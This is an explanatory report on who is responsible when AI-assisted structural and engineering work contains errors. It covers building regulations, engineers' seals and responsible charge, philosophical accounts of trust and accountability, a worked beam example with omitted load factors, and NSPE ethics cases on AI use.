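# Trust in AI-assisted work and responsibility for a program's errors

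## How responsibility for a building's design is assigned

Engineers, architects and surveyors have used computer programs for decades, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI). Here, "program" means any software that produces or checks work, from a conventional calculation package to an AI model. All such programs sometimes give wrong answers. When an error reaches a finished building, the law requires people and firms to explain it, put it right and perhaps pay for it. The law cannot give these tasks to the software because, as *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out, no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person.

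In January 2026 the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*. It reported a marked rise across the United States in the use of AI to produce plans and technical analyses, but gave no figures.

### Five senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a ship's captain who has charge of his passengers, drinks, loses the ship and ends up in court. Hart could use the word to describe every stage of the story, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells. Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's list of meanings to AI, and the list also applies to buildings once accountability is added.

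Suppose an engineer sizes the steel brackets for a balcony on a new block of flats to carry a light timber deck. Late in the job, the architect changes the deck to stone paving and forgets to tell her. During a party the balcony collapses, and a guest breaks a leg.

Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The stone, the brackets and the crowd were together enough to bring the balcony down, and the brackets and the crowd would not have been enough without the stone. The stone was therefore a cause, and so was the architect's decision to use it. The test identifies causes but does not rank them by importance. Under it, objects and programs can be causes as well as people.

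Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The engineer had to size the brackets, and the architect had to tell her about changes. Each had their duty before anything went wrong. A program can have such tasks, but it cannot owe anyone a duty.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. According to Porter and colleagues, the person must have caused the outcome, been able to choose otherwise and been able to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. The architect meets all of these conditions. The engineer helped to cause the fall, since the brackets were hers, but blaming her would be a mistake because she could not have known about the stone.

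She is still accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An investigator or a licensing board can call for the engineer's calculations, and she has to produce them even though they will clear her. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the engineer would only be supplying information.

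Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise put it right. A court will ask whether the architect worked with the skill and care of a reasonably competent architect. If he did not, his employer will probably pay the guest, even though the employer was not at fault, because the law makes employers answer for the negligence of their staff. A blameless party can therefore end up paying instead of the person at fault. Johnson goes further and says that strict liability, which is liability without fault, can apply to parties with no causal link to the harm. Her example is a company that sold a defective product after doing everything possible to make it safe, but the company did make the product, so the example does not quite show this. Porter and colleagues hold that causation is always necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but never sufficient for either.

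### Who does what on a project

The client commissions the building and pays for it. The architect designs its layout and appearance and usually coordinates the other designers, including the structural engineer, who works out what will hold it up. The contractor builds it. In England these people have had explicit legal duties since October 2023 under Part 2A of *The Building Regulations 2010*. The client must allow enough time and resources and take all reasonable steps to appoint competent people. Where a project has more than one contractor, the client must also appoint a principal designer, who controls and coordinates the design work, and a principal contractor, who does the same for the construction work.

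A contractor's duty is stricter than a designer's. A designer must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to the design would comply with the rules. A contractor must ensure that the work complies, with no mention of reasonable steps. Under Britain's separate rules on construction safety, the Health and Safety Executive's *What do I need to do?* counts anyone who prepares or modifies drawings, specifications or design calculations as a designer, even a tradesperson.

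American practice also uses the title "engineer of record". Under New Hampshire's statute, reprinted in Ezekiel Enterprises' *New Hampshire Statutes, Rules, & Ethics for Professional Engineers* (2024), this is the engineer who seals a project's drawings, reports or documents. By sealing them, the engineer acknowledges having prepared or coordinated them, or having directly supervised the subordinates who did. The engineer of record is not responsible for work that other professional engineers on the project have sealed.

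Some designs also go to an independent checker, though an ordinary floor beam rarely gets more than a colleague's review. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, British guidance on engineering software, cites the graded checks in the UK standard for major roads and bridges. The two upper categories require the checker's people, process and tools to be independent of the designer's. The Institution takes this to mean that the checker can't use the same AI model as the designer.

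Building control is the public check on building work, but it does less than people often expect. Runnymede Borough Council's *Client, designer and contractor dutyholder responsibilities*, written for builders in one English district, explains that building control inspects and enforces but will not offer design advice or solutions. Before the council issues a completion certificate, the client, principal designer and principal contractor must each declare that they have fulfilled their duties and that, to the best of their knowledge, the work complies. The certificate does not relieve them of those duties.

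Part 2A gives the company that supplied the software no duty unless it does design work itself. An engineer who hands a calculation to a program has delegated a task. The Welsh Government's *Design and building work meeting building requirements* (2026), which covers duties that took effect in Wales in July 2026, states that principal designers may delegate functions to others but keep the legal responsibilities. The Institution of Structural Engineers applies the same principle to AI, holding whoever used the model to create the work responsible for its quality.

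### What the licence and the seal are for

Few clients, and almost no occupants, can tell a good structural calculation from a bad one. Licensing addresses this by restricting the work to people who have proved their knowledge and giving a public body power over them afterwards. Each US state or territory has its own licensing arrangements. NCEES, the national council of the licensing boards, offers legislators a template, the *Model Law* (2023), whose stated purpose is to safeguard the health, safety and welfare of the public. It makes practising engineering without a licence unlawful and makes the licence depend on education, experience and examinations.

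A licensed engineer may obtain a seal, a mark that shows the state, the engineer's name and licence number, and the words "professional engineer". An engineer who seals and signs a document takes responsibility for it. Under the Oklahoma Administrative Rules' *Use of seal*, the seal and signature certify that the licensee did the work or had "responsible charge" of it, meaning direct control and personal supervision. Each sheet needs the seal of the engineer responsible for it, and two engineers may seal the same document if a note states which subject each is responsible for. Unlicensed people may not do the engineering and then find an engineer to seal it. Alabama's rule, which the law firm Baker Donelson quotes in a survey of such provisions, explicitly states that a licensee who applies the seal accepts responsibility for the documents.

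A seal on a document identifies an engineer who can be penalized for it, but does not make a beam any stronger. Under the NCEES template, anybody may file a complaint against an engineer. If the board brings charges and the parties do not settle, it holds a hearing where the engineer can give evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The board can then reprimand or fine the engineer, or suspend or revoke her license. This process fits almost every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. An engineer who seals work that she neither did nor supervised can be disciplined even if the work is perfect.

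England has no general licence for structural engineers. The regulations require anyone who does design work to have the necessary skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours, and forbid anyone without them from accepting the work. Professional institutions award chartered status, which many clients look for.

### How AI enters the work

To design a floor, an engineer must find the building code clauses that apply, build an analysis model (a simplified mathematical version of the structure), choose a size for each member, and write up the results in calculations, drawings and a report. AI tools now exist for all of these steps, but some are more mature than others. In July 2025, NCSEA, the American council of structural engineers' associations, listed tools for searching building codes, generators of early design options and automated design assistants. It also found little AI in mainstream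 engineering software and no comprehensive tool for writing reports. Researchers have gone further than practitioners had by then. *Responsible AI in structural engineering* (Plevris and Hosamo, 2025) surveys work on speeding up structural simulation, predicting wind and earthquake loads, and generating designs automatically.

The largest change may come from drawings, because AI is beginning to automate the production of construction documents. Niknaz Aftahi, who runs a platform that connects design firms with software, said in a March 2026 article from the American Society of Civil Engineers that these documents take about 70% of an architect's time on a project.

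Unlike a program that has learned its method from examples, a conventional calculation package applies formulas that its developers wrote down. It always gives the same answer for the same beam, and its manual explains the method, so an engineer can follow the calculation by hand. It can still be wrong if a developer made a mistake in a formula or a user typed in the wrong load. But a faulty formula gives the same wrong result to everyone who enters the same data, and once someone finds the fault, the supplier can warn every customer.

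The developers of a learned model adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes out the steps from question to answer, which is why, according to Porter and colleagues, the outputs are less certain than those of traditional software. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, also usually select each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce two different answers. The supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name. A language model can print its working, including clause numbers, and an engineer can check that text against the building code. But the text is another output and does not document the program's method as a manual does.

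Learned models also fail in their own ways. In June 2025 the Institution of Structural Engineers listed arithmetic slips, invented formulas and clauses, mixed-up units, and wrong answers stated confidently. It advised engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior who doesn't ask for help, and not to let it do calculations at all. Part of that list is out of date, because models have improved greatly since then and a tool can hand the arithmetic to a conventional solver, which will do it correctly. But if the solver receives the wrong load, its answer will be wrong for the building even though the arithmetic is correct. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told ASCE that even a model that is right 98% of the time should not control the whole design process, because the remaining 2% becomes harder to find.

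### A beam without its load factors

A steel beam 4 m long, supported at each end, carries part of a floor. The floor holds the beam's upper edge in place along its whole length so that the beam cannot buckle sideways. Engineers call such a beam fully restrained. The permanent load, which is the weight of the floor and the beam, is 40 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), or roughly four tonnes per metre. The variable load of people, furniture and stored goods is 50 kN/m.

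The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, require the designer to multiply these loads by safety factors before checking the beam's strength: 1.35 for the permanent load and 1.5 for the variable load. The factors allow for loads heavier than expected and for inaccuracies in the calculation. The designer then works out the bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam. For a load w spread evenly over a span L, the largest moment is M = wL²/8, at mid-span. The correct calculation is:

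w = 1.35 × 40 + 1.5 × 50 = 129 kN/m

M = 129 × 4² / 8 = 258 kNm

The engineer uses an AI tool, and the tool leaves the factors out:

w = 40 + 50 = 90 kN/m

M = 90 × 4² / 8 = 180 kNm

The tool selects an IPE 330 in S275 steel for this moment. An IPE 330 is a standard I-shaped section 330 mm deep, and S275 is a common grade of steel. The beam can resist about 221 kNm, and the tool reports that it uses 81% of this capacity (180/221). The true figure is 117% (258/221), so the beam fails. The next size up, an IPE 360, can resist about 280 kNm. It would have passed at 92% and used about 32 kg more steel.

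The arithmetic in the output is right on every line. The 90 kN/m is a familiar number, because engineers use loads without factors when they check how far a beam will sag. A result of 81% looks like a sensible design with spare capacity. The engineer reads the output, finds it plausible and signs.

The beam does not collapse, because it can resist a moment of 221 kNm and the full load of 90 kN/m produces 180 kNm. On most days the floor carries much less than that. At full load the beam would sag by about 12 mm, which nobody would notice. But the code requires a strength of 1.43 times the full-load moment, and this beam has 1.23 times. Nearly half of the required margin is missing, and the rest has to cover an overloaded storeroom, a weak batch of steel or a later tenant with heavier equipment. A licensing board could already discipline the engineer for negligence, since the American template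 does not require an injury. But somebody would have to complain first, and nobody has a reason to recheck the calculation while the floor is in ordinary use.

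## The argument that trust in buildings rests on accountable people

The tenants above that beam will never see its calculation. They will furnish the rooms and invite friends round without a thought for the steel under the floor. Many people in the building professions think that tenants are right to feel safe because a named professional answers for the design. They also think that this is why AI cannot take the professional's place. The full argument has five steps:

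- P1: The people who use a building cannot check its design, so they depend on others.
- P2: That dependence is well founded only if someone is accountable for the work.
- P3: A program cannot be accountable.
- P4: A professional can check a program's output well enough to make it their own.
- P5: So it is fair to hold that professional responsible for errors in it.

P5 is the conclusion. P1 to P3 show at most that some person must be accountable, and that person could be the engineer, her employer or somebody at the company that sold the program. P4 picks out the engineer, since it would be hard to justify blaming her for an error she had no real chance of finding. Psychologists' experiments on how well people check a program's work bear directly on P4. Some philosophers reject P5 because they think AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

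Common Edge's *The Liability Question*, an essay from a non-profit website about architecture, comes closest to stating the argument in full. It points out that contracts, permits and liability insurance all assume that someone will answer for the decisions in a building. Responsibility for those decisions "must remain traceable to identifiable professionals", and an architect cannot defend a decision by saying that a model recommended it. The essay also gives a reason to want a responsible person even when the program makes no mistakes. A program that maximises rentable area will reliably produce denser buildings, and somebody has to decide whether rentable area was the right thing to maximise.

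Surveyors make the same case. In *The human factor in AI-assisted decision making*, an article for the magazine of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), Pio Kivlehan (2026) asked Claire Hookham who is responsible when AI gets something wrong. Hookham, an associate professor at the University of the Built Environment, replied that "accountability cannot be delegated to an algorithm". She thinks courts, regulators and clients are unlikely to accept "the AI made the mistake" as a sufficient defence. Constructing Excellence's *Building trust in AI*, a report of a discussion among members of a British construction group, takes the same position on responsibility and adds that AI may make it harder to trace who made, checked or approved a decision.

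These are mostly claims about where responsibility falls at present. P5 is the separate claim that this is fair, and a well-settled rule can still be unfair to someone. Hookham also names two responsible parties, the qualified professional and the organisation that deploys the technology, while P5 covers only the professional.

### Why occupants cannot check for themselves

Most people believe many things for which they have no evidence of their own. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists some of his, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He concluded that such beliefs need not be irrational.

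Hardwig's reasoning also applies to the floor. The engineer's evidence that the floor is safe consists of the loads, the calculation and the building code. A tenant has none of this evidence, but may have good reasons to believe that the engineer has good reasons to think the floor is safe. For Hardwig, that is enough to make the tenant's belief rational. The tenant's reasons are that the engineer has the training and has done the work needed to find out. It does not matter that the tenant has not done that work, could perhaps never learn to do it, and might not follow the calculation if he saw it. If it did matter, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

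Hardwig goes further and argues that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A tenant who insisted on judging the beam himself would end up with a cruder opinion than the engineer's. He could pay a surveyor to look at it, but a layperson who checks one expert by asking another still depends on experts.

Hardwig holds that the tenant's reasons are not evidence that the floor is safe, because the case for its safety is no stronger after the tenant hears about the engineer than before. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects the claim that they have no evidence. P1 holds on either view. Tenants can notice a wide crack or a bouncing floor, but nothing they could notice would reveal the missing load factors.

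Hardwig adds that a chain of people who believe something on each other's authority has to end with someone who holds the evidence. In the beam example, the tenants relied on the engineer, and she relied on the tool. If she had checked the loads, the chain would have ended with her. With a conventional calculation package, part of the chain would have continued to the developers who wrote and tested the formulas. But nobody wrote out the steps by which a language model reached its answer, so there may be no one in the chain who holds the evidence for this beam.

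She might reply that the tool's good record is a reason to believe its output. It is, but the tenants have the same kind of reason for believing her. She would then be relying on the tool much as they rely on her, and they could infer from her signature only that she had chosen a tool with a good record.

### Whether the dependence needs an accountable person

On Hardwig's account, the tenants need good reasons to think that the engineer is competent and has done the work. A licence that she could lose is one of several such reasons, so the account does not require accountability. P2 is the stronger claim that without an accountable person, the tenants' dependence is not well founded at all.

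That is too strong. A family renting a terraced house built in 1880 has decent grounds for using the stairs, because people have used them for well over a century. The landlord answers for the upkeep, but everyone who designed the house is dead and no board or court can question them. A defender of P2 can fairly reply that a new building has no such record, and that a record only covers the loads a building has already carried. The under-designed beam could hold for forty years and then fail under a later tenant's heavy equipment. So accountability may matter most where there is no long record, as in a new building.

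A deeper difficulty is how accountability relates to trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust someone is to depend on their good will. One can rely on a person for other reasons, such as their habits or fears, so "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier also imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves. They may keep buying food because they count on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards.

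Suppose tenants feel safe because the licensing board could take away the engineer's licence. They are counting on her fear of a penalty, which Baier would call reliance rather than trust. Accountability would then be a substitute for trust, although the argument is that trust rests on it.

Part of the answer is that people can have mixed motives. Baier's shopkeeper wants to protect his profits and also does not want his customers to come to harm, so they can rely on the first motive while trusting the second. Most engineers are probably like him. But good will is a lot to expect between strangers. Sebastian Deckker, a valuer at the property firm Savills, told Pio Kivlehan that trust is probably the most important factor in his work, and that there is no substitute for a phone call or a meeting over coffee. His clients can judge his good will, but most of the people who later live in the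 flats he values will never hear of him.

A less demanding account does not require good will: to trust someone is to rely on a person who can be held to a commitment and can let one down. "Trust" has that meaning here unless otherwise stated. An engineer who seals a drawing makes such a commitment to people she will never meet. The penalty enforces the commitment but is only part of it, since she would let the tenants down by breaking the commitment even if no board ever found out. Baier allows for much of this. She accepts that people can trust without noticing it, and that the person they trust may not notice either. She also thinks of trusting as entrusting, in which one person leaves something valuable in another's care and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. An engineer's discretion includes the choice of program.

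In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture to auditors, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) is more interested in trustworthiness than in trust. She argues that trust is only worth having if people place it in those who deserve it. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents refused a safe measles vaccine. To place trust well, people need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. They can gather it themselves when dealing with a newsagent, but they need indirect evidence when dealing with institutions and with experts whose work they can't follow. Systems of accountability are one way to provide it.

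According to O'Neill, such systems should give people a reason to do their work properly, by finding and penalising those who do not, and give everyone else usable evidence about whom to trust. She thinks many fail at one or both. For example, doctors have to give patients consent forms that the patients often cannot understand. The signed form protects the doctor from liability but gives the patient very little information. She also observes that polls generally reported falling trust in professionals and institutions over the twenty or thirty years in which governments and regulators were strengthening accountability. She does not say that one caused the other, but she is astonished that so few researchers have studied the possible link.

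The engineer's seal does the first job reasonably well, at least in principle, because an engineer who seals careless work can lose her livelihood. It does the second job less well. It is evidence that the engineer passed her examinations and that a board can discipline her, but it is weak evidence about any particular calculation. A drawing with the under-designed beam carries the same seal as a correct one, and the tenants are unlikely to see the drawing anyway. AI makes the seal weaker evidence if it tempts engineers to sign output they have not checked, because the drawing will look the same whether they checked it or not.

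A weaker version of P2 is easier to defend. Having someone accountable is a good reason to depend on a building that has no record yet, provided that accountability changes how people work.

### Why a program cannot answer for its work

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argued that this was a mistake, and compared three philosophical accounts of what it means for one party to trust another to do something.

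| What trust involves | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is confident that B will do it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A believes that B is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B could betray A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motive that A expects of B | None needed | Good will towards A | A commitment to A |

AI can satisfy everything in the rational account, but Ryan denies that this account describes trust, because it treats trust as only a prediction. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, and so rely on him, without trusting him. For Ryan, AI fails the two richer accounts because it has no feelings towards the people who use it and is not a fitting target of blame.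 When it fails, its users may be disappointed but are not betrayed, like the owner of a lift that is out of order or a dog that tears up the sofa.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Ryan considered only "narrow" AI, which developers build for particular tasks, and today's language models are far more general. He also described AI's emotional reactions as predefined and programmed, which fits a learned model poorly. But his point about blame does not depend on how general the program is or how its makers built it. Nobody would think it fair to punish the tool for leaving out the load factors, and it is hard to say what punishing it would involve.

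P3, though, is about accountability rather than trust, the subject of Ryan's conclusion. A language model can meet part of Bovens's definition of accountability. It can produce an explanation of its choice of beam, however unreliable, and an investigator can question it and judge the answers. The requirement to face consequences is harder to meet, because a supplier can withdraw or retrain a faulty model, but that is a repair, like recalibrating a set of scales.

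The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that the law deters people because they suffer when they lose their status, liberty or property. She wrote that there was no way to build an AI system that such threats would sway as they sway a human being, or even another social animal. If AI systems were legal persons, each would be "the ultimate shell company", which its owners could use to escape their own obligations.

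Companies do not suffer either, but the law can hold them to account because they have assets, and owners, directors and staff who care what happens to them. A program owns nothing. If a legislature allowed it to own money, someone would have to provide the money, and would naturally provide as little as the law permitted. The program would then be like the shell company Bryson describes.

Some technical writers call AI systems accountable. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Built Environment Decision-Making* (Behzadan, 2024) lists accountability among nine qualities of a trustworthy system, following the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines accountability as how closely the design, development and deployment of a model comply with laws and standards. This measures what people did when they built and installed the system, so it's compatible with P3.

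*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, challenges the argument more directly. It argues that in some circumstances it would be better to give AI systems legal duties of their own. At present, saying that an AI system broke the law can only mean that it did something that would have been illegal if a person had done it. A legislature could give AI systems duties, so P3 depends partly on present law and could change. But a duty alone would not give the program anything to lose, and a guest with a broken leg would still need a person or a company to pay.

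Bryson wants the people behind a program to be answerable for it. She says developers should record who wrote which code and when, which data and software libraries they used, and how they tested the result. They should be liable for damage unless they can show that they took proper care. To those who say that AI is too complex for this, she replies that a banker's brain is far more obscure than any program, yet societies hold banks to account through their records. As an example, she says that after every fatal driverless car crash, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. An investigator would learn less from a language model's log, which would record what the engineer typed and what came back but probably not why the load factors were missing. The log might well be enough, though, to establish who did what.

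Bryson and Ryan both support P3 but offer little support for P5. Bryson wants the manufacturer or the owner and operator to answer for damage. Ryan wants responsibility to lie with the people who develop and deploy AI as well as those who use it, who include an engineer who signs the output. If Bryson and Ryan are right that a program cannot be accountable, that is at least as good a reason to hold the supplier responsible as to hold the engineer responsible.

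### Accounts on which people can trust machines

Psychologists generally accept that people can trust a machine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine, since an operator who trusts a system may still be too busy to switch it on.

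The definition is useful because it lets researchers ask whether trust is well calibrated, which for Lee and See means that it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Trust can also be more or less specific. An engineer has specific trust if she accepts a tool's arithmetic but looks up the loads herself, which would have saved her from the error in the beam example.

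None of this contradicts Ryan, because he and the psychologists mean different things by "trust". Lee and See warn that machines have no intentions, and that loyalty and benevolence, which are central to trust between people, have no direct equivalent in automation. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Trust had more influence on the decision to hand over when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, their decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to others. Lee and See suggest that people working with a machine may feel that the final responsibility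 is theirs. If engineers feel the same about AI, that is encouraging for P4, but running a pasteurisation plant is very different from designing a building. Behzadan cites an analysis of 490 articles from 1985 to 2021 that found no earlier study of trust in AI in architecture, engineering and construction.

Several philosophers also defend trust in technology. Behzadan reports that Philip Nickel defines it as the willingness of a person or group to rely on the technology, which is reliance in this report's terminology. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that people can have "quasi-trust" in artefacts that appear to them as something like another person. Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced and may help companies to obscure their own responsibility. He also cites Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of technology, who points out that artificial agents act on criteria from their design or development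 and are not motivated by emotions or attitudes. An account of trust that does not require such motives can still apply to these agents.

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion have the most developed of these views. As *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and good will is optional. A program's obligations come from its functions, which come from its designers' intentions and from what it has a history of doing successfully. Kelp and Simion (2024) defend the account against four critics in *Trustworthy AI*. The account has an advantage, because it makes sense of the thought that the tool *ought* to have included the load factors and did not merely behave unexpectedly. But a heart also ought to pump blood, and nobody can call a heart to account for stopping. So a program could have obligations of this sort and P3 would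 still be true.

*Trust in Medical AI* (2025) separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, and finds that both have reliance, risk and adherence to ethical principles at their core. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* (2023), a study of a decision-support tool for use during childbirth, suggests that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to the people and processes behind it. This suggestion fits buildings well. An engineer who says she trusts her calculation package probably means that she trusts its developers to have tested it.

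### Codes, inspection, redundancy and insurance

If trust in a technology can really be trust in the people and processes behind it, trust in a building may be too. The sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), describes going upstairs in his own house. He knows that the structure could in principle collapse, and he knows very little about how the architect and the builder worked, but he isn't afraid. He says he has to trust their competence, but his faith is more in the expert knowledge they applied. Experience that such knowledge generally works supports this faith, and so do the regulators who oversee the experts.

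Philosophers disagree about what it means to trust an organisation. As Ryan reports, some think an organisation can have commitments of its own, while others think trusting it just means trusting the people in it. Either way, trusting an organisation differs from trusting a friend. The handbook chapter *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) points out that what builds trust between two people, or in a small community, is often unavailable when people deal with an institution. Lee and See describe trust in institutions as resting on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules.

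This suggests an alternative to P2. Perhaps buildings are safe because of building codes, inspection, redundancy and insurance, and the accountable engineer contributes very little. There seems to be no good measurement of how much any of these contributes, so the comparison has to be based on how each one works.

Building codes have the strongest claim. They turn the experience of many engineers into rules, and a designer who applies the rules protects the tenants even if she has forgotten why the factor on variable load is 1.5. But somebody has to apply the code to each building, and in the beam example the tool did not. The beam stood up partly through luck, because steel sections come in fixed sizes and the smallest one that could carry 180 kNm had 23% to spare. A code also cannot make up for what the designer does not know, such as the stone deck the architect forgot to mention.

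An inspector on site can confirm that the contractor has installed the IPE 330 steel beam shown on the drawing. To find out that it should have been an IPE 360, someone has to check the calculation and ask the engineer why it leaves out the load factors. The engineer then has to explain her work to a person who can reject it, which is a form of accountability. The inspector is accountable too, because inspectors can lose their jobs. So inspection is not really an alternative to accountable people, because it relies on them.

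Redundancy means that a structure has more than one way of carrying its load, so if one beam fails, its neighbours can take over. It doesn't require anyone to be accountable once the building is up, and it protects tenants from mistakes that nobody has noticed. But it works best when the mistakes are unrelated. A tool that leaves out the safety factors for one beam may well leave them out for every beam on the floor, and the neighbours will then lack the same margin. An engineer who uses one tool for the whole building might create this problem, whereas an isolated slip with a calculator would not.

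Insurance pays for damage and does not directly prevent it, though an insurer may refuse to cover a careless firm or charge it more. A building owner's own policy can pay for repairs whoever was at fault. Professional liability insurance pays when the insured professional is liable, so it requires an accountable person and cannot replace one. It also weakens the effect of liability, since the insurer bears much of the cost. Disciplinary action is harder to pass on, because an insurer cannot serve an engineer's suspension for her.

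If a country kept its codes, inspectors and insurers but stopped holding designers to account, most of its buildings would still stand. Designers would still have the codes, and few of them want to hurt anyone. People in a hurry would change first, because they would have less reason to check a calculation that looked right. Nobody knows how large the effect would be. O'Neill warns that there is no quick way to find out how much a system of accountability improves people's work, and that a badly designed one can make it worse.

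Losing accountability would matter most in situations that rules do not cover. Lee and See note that rules can raise people's expectations of good performance in normal conditions and do harm when conditions depart from normal. The change from timber to stone on the balcony was one such departure. The engineer could look up how to design for stone in a code, but she needed someone with a duty to pass on changes to tell her that the stone was coming. A designer who has to explain a failure may also discover that the tool left out the load factors, and other engineers who used it can then recheck their own beams. Without the duty to explain, she could repair the one floor and tell no one.

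Accountability also gives injured people someone to claim against. *'Sue me, please'*, an Open University blog post, imagines an AI roofer that drops a tile through a car windscreen. The car's owner might have to pursue the manufacturer, the software provider or the contractor who hired the machine, and the post suggests that being legally straightforward could become a human worker's biggest selling point. This probably overstates how simple human cases are. The balcony case involved no AI, but working out who should pay still involved an architect, his employer and an engineer.

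Most of these benefits depend on the accountable person being able to affect the result. The threat of suspension gives an engineer a reason to check a tool's output more carefully. For a single beam that may be enough, because the factors are missing from the first line of the calculation. But a large building has thousands of members, and the tool may have got nearly all of them right.

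## What a professional must do before signing AI-assisted work

Long before AI, engineers were sealing more work than one person could recalculate. The structural drawings for a large building can take a team several months, and the engineer who seals them has done only part of the work herself. Professional rules therefore cover how closely she must direct and check the rest, and several professional bodies have now applied such rules to AI. These rules matter for P4 because they describe what an engineer must do before she can call a program's output her own work.

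### Responsible charge

American licensing boards require an engineer to have responsible charge of anything she seals, which means direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers, a membership organisation, defines the term more fully in *Responsible Charge*. Under this definition, the engineer must be actively engaged in the work from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions herself or direct and control those who make them. Reviewing documents after they are prepared is not enough if she had no part in the design, and the definition makes no exception for a very careful review.

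NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on real and hypothetical cases. The opinions are guidance for engineers, but only a licensing board can suspend or revoke a licence.

### The engineer who checked the report but not the drawings

The review board considered AI in Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A client hired an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", to write a report on an organic compound that was becoming a pollution concern, and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The report had to analyze groundwater data from that site. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had just retired. Engineer A used AI for both the report and the design documents, and had never used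 the drafting tool before.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching for phrases online to make sure they did not match existing text, and rewording some passages. Engineer A then sealed the report and sent it to the client, marked as a draft. Engineer A gave the drawings a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. Neither document mentioned AI.

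The client found the report's introduction exceptionally polished and its data analysis less so, as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied. The drawings had some misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required, so the client told Engineer A to revise them.

The review board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A knew the subject and had kept the document under their direction and control by reviewing it thoroughly, much as they could have done with an intern's draft. Using AI to help with the writing was not deceptive either. But Engineer A had entered the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out citations to technical sources.

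The opinion treats putting the information into an "open-source interface" as equivalent to placing it in the public domain, but a firm can run an open-source model on its own computers, where no outsider sees the data. The supplier of a closed commercial service, by contrast, may store everything an engineer types. Permission should therefore depend on who receives the data, not on the software's licence.

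Engineer A was at fault for sealing the drawings without having maintained responsible charge over the AI drafting tool and its output, though using the tool was not unethical in itself. The review board took the errors as a sign of insufficient review, and held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people. It found that Engineer A had violated both licensing law and NSPE's code.

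The review board's third conclusion was that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, because engineers have no such duty for other design software. But earlier in the opinion, the board wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, and that this warranted disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit for engineering work. It ended by advising engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

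Nobody came to harm, because the client noticed the missing safety features, which most clients could not have done.

### Earlier rulings on design software

In Case 90-6, *Use Of Cadd System*, NSPE's review board considered two engineers who had sealed documents prepared with computer-assisted drafting and design systems. One had prepared the documents himself, and the other had directed the people who prepared them. The board found that both had acted ethically, provided that they had checked and reviewed the plans "in some detail".

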